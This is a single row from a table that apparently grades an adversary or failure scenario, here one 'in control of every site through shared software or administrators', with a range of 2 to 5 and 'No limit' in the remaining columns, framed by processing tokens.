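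| In control of every site through shared software or administrators | 2 to 5 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
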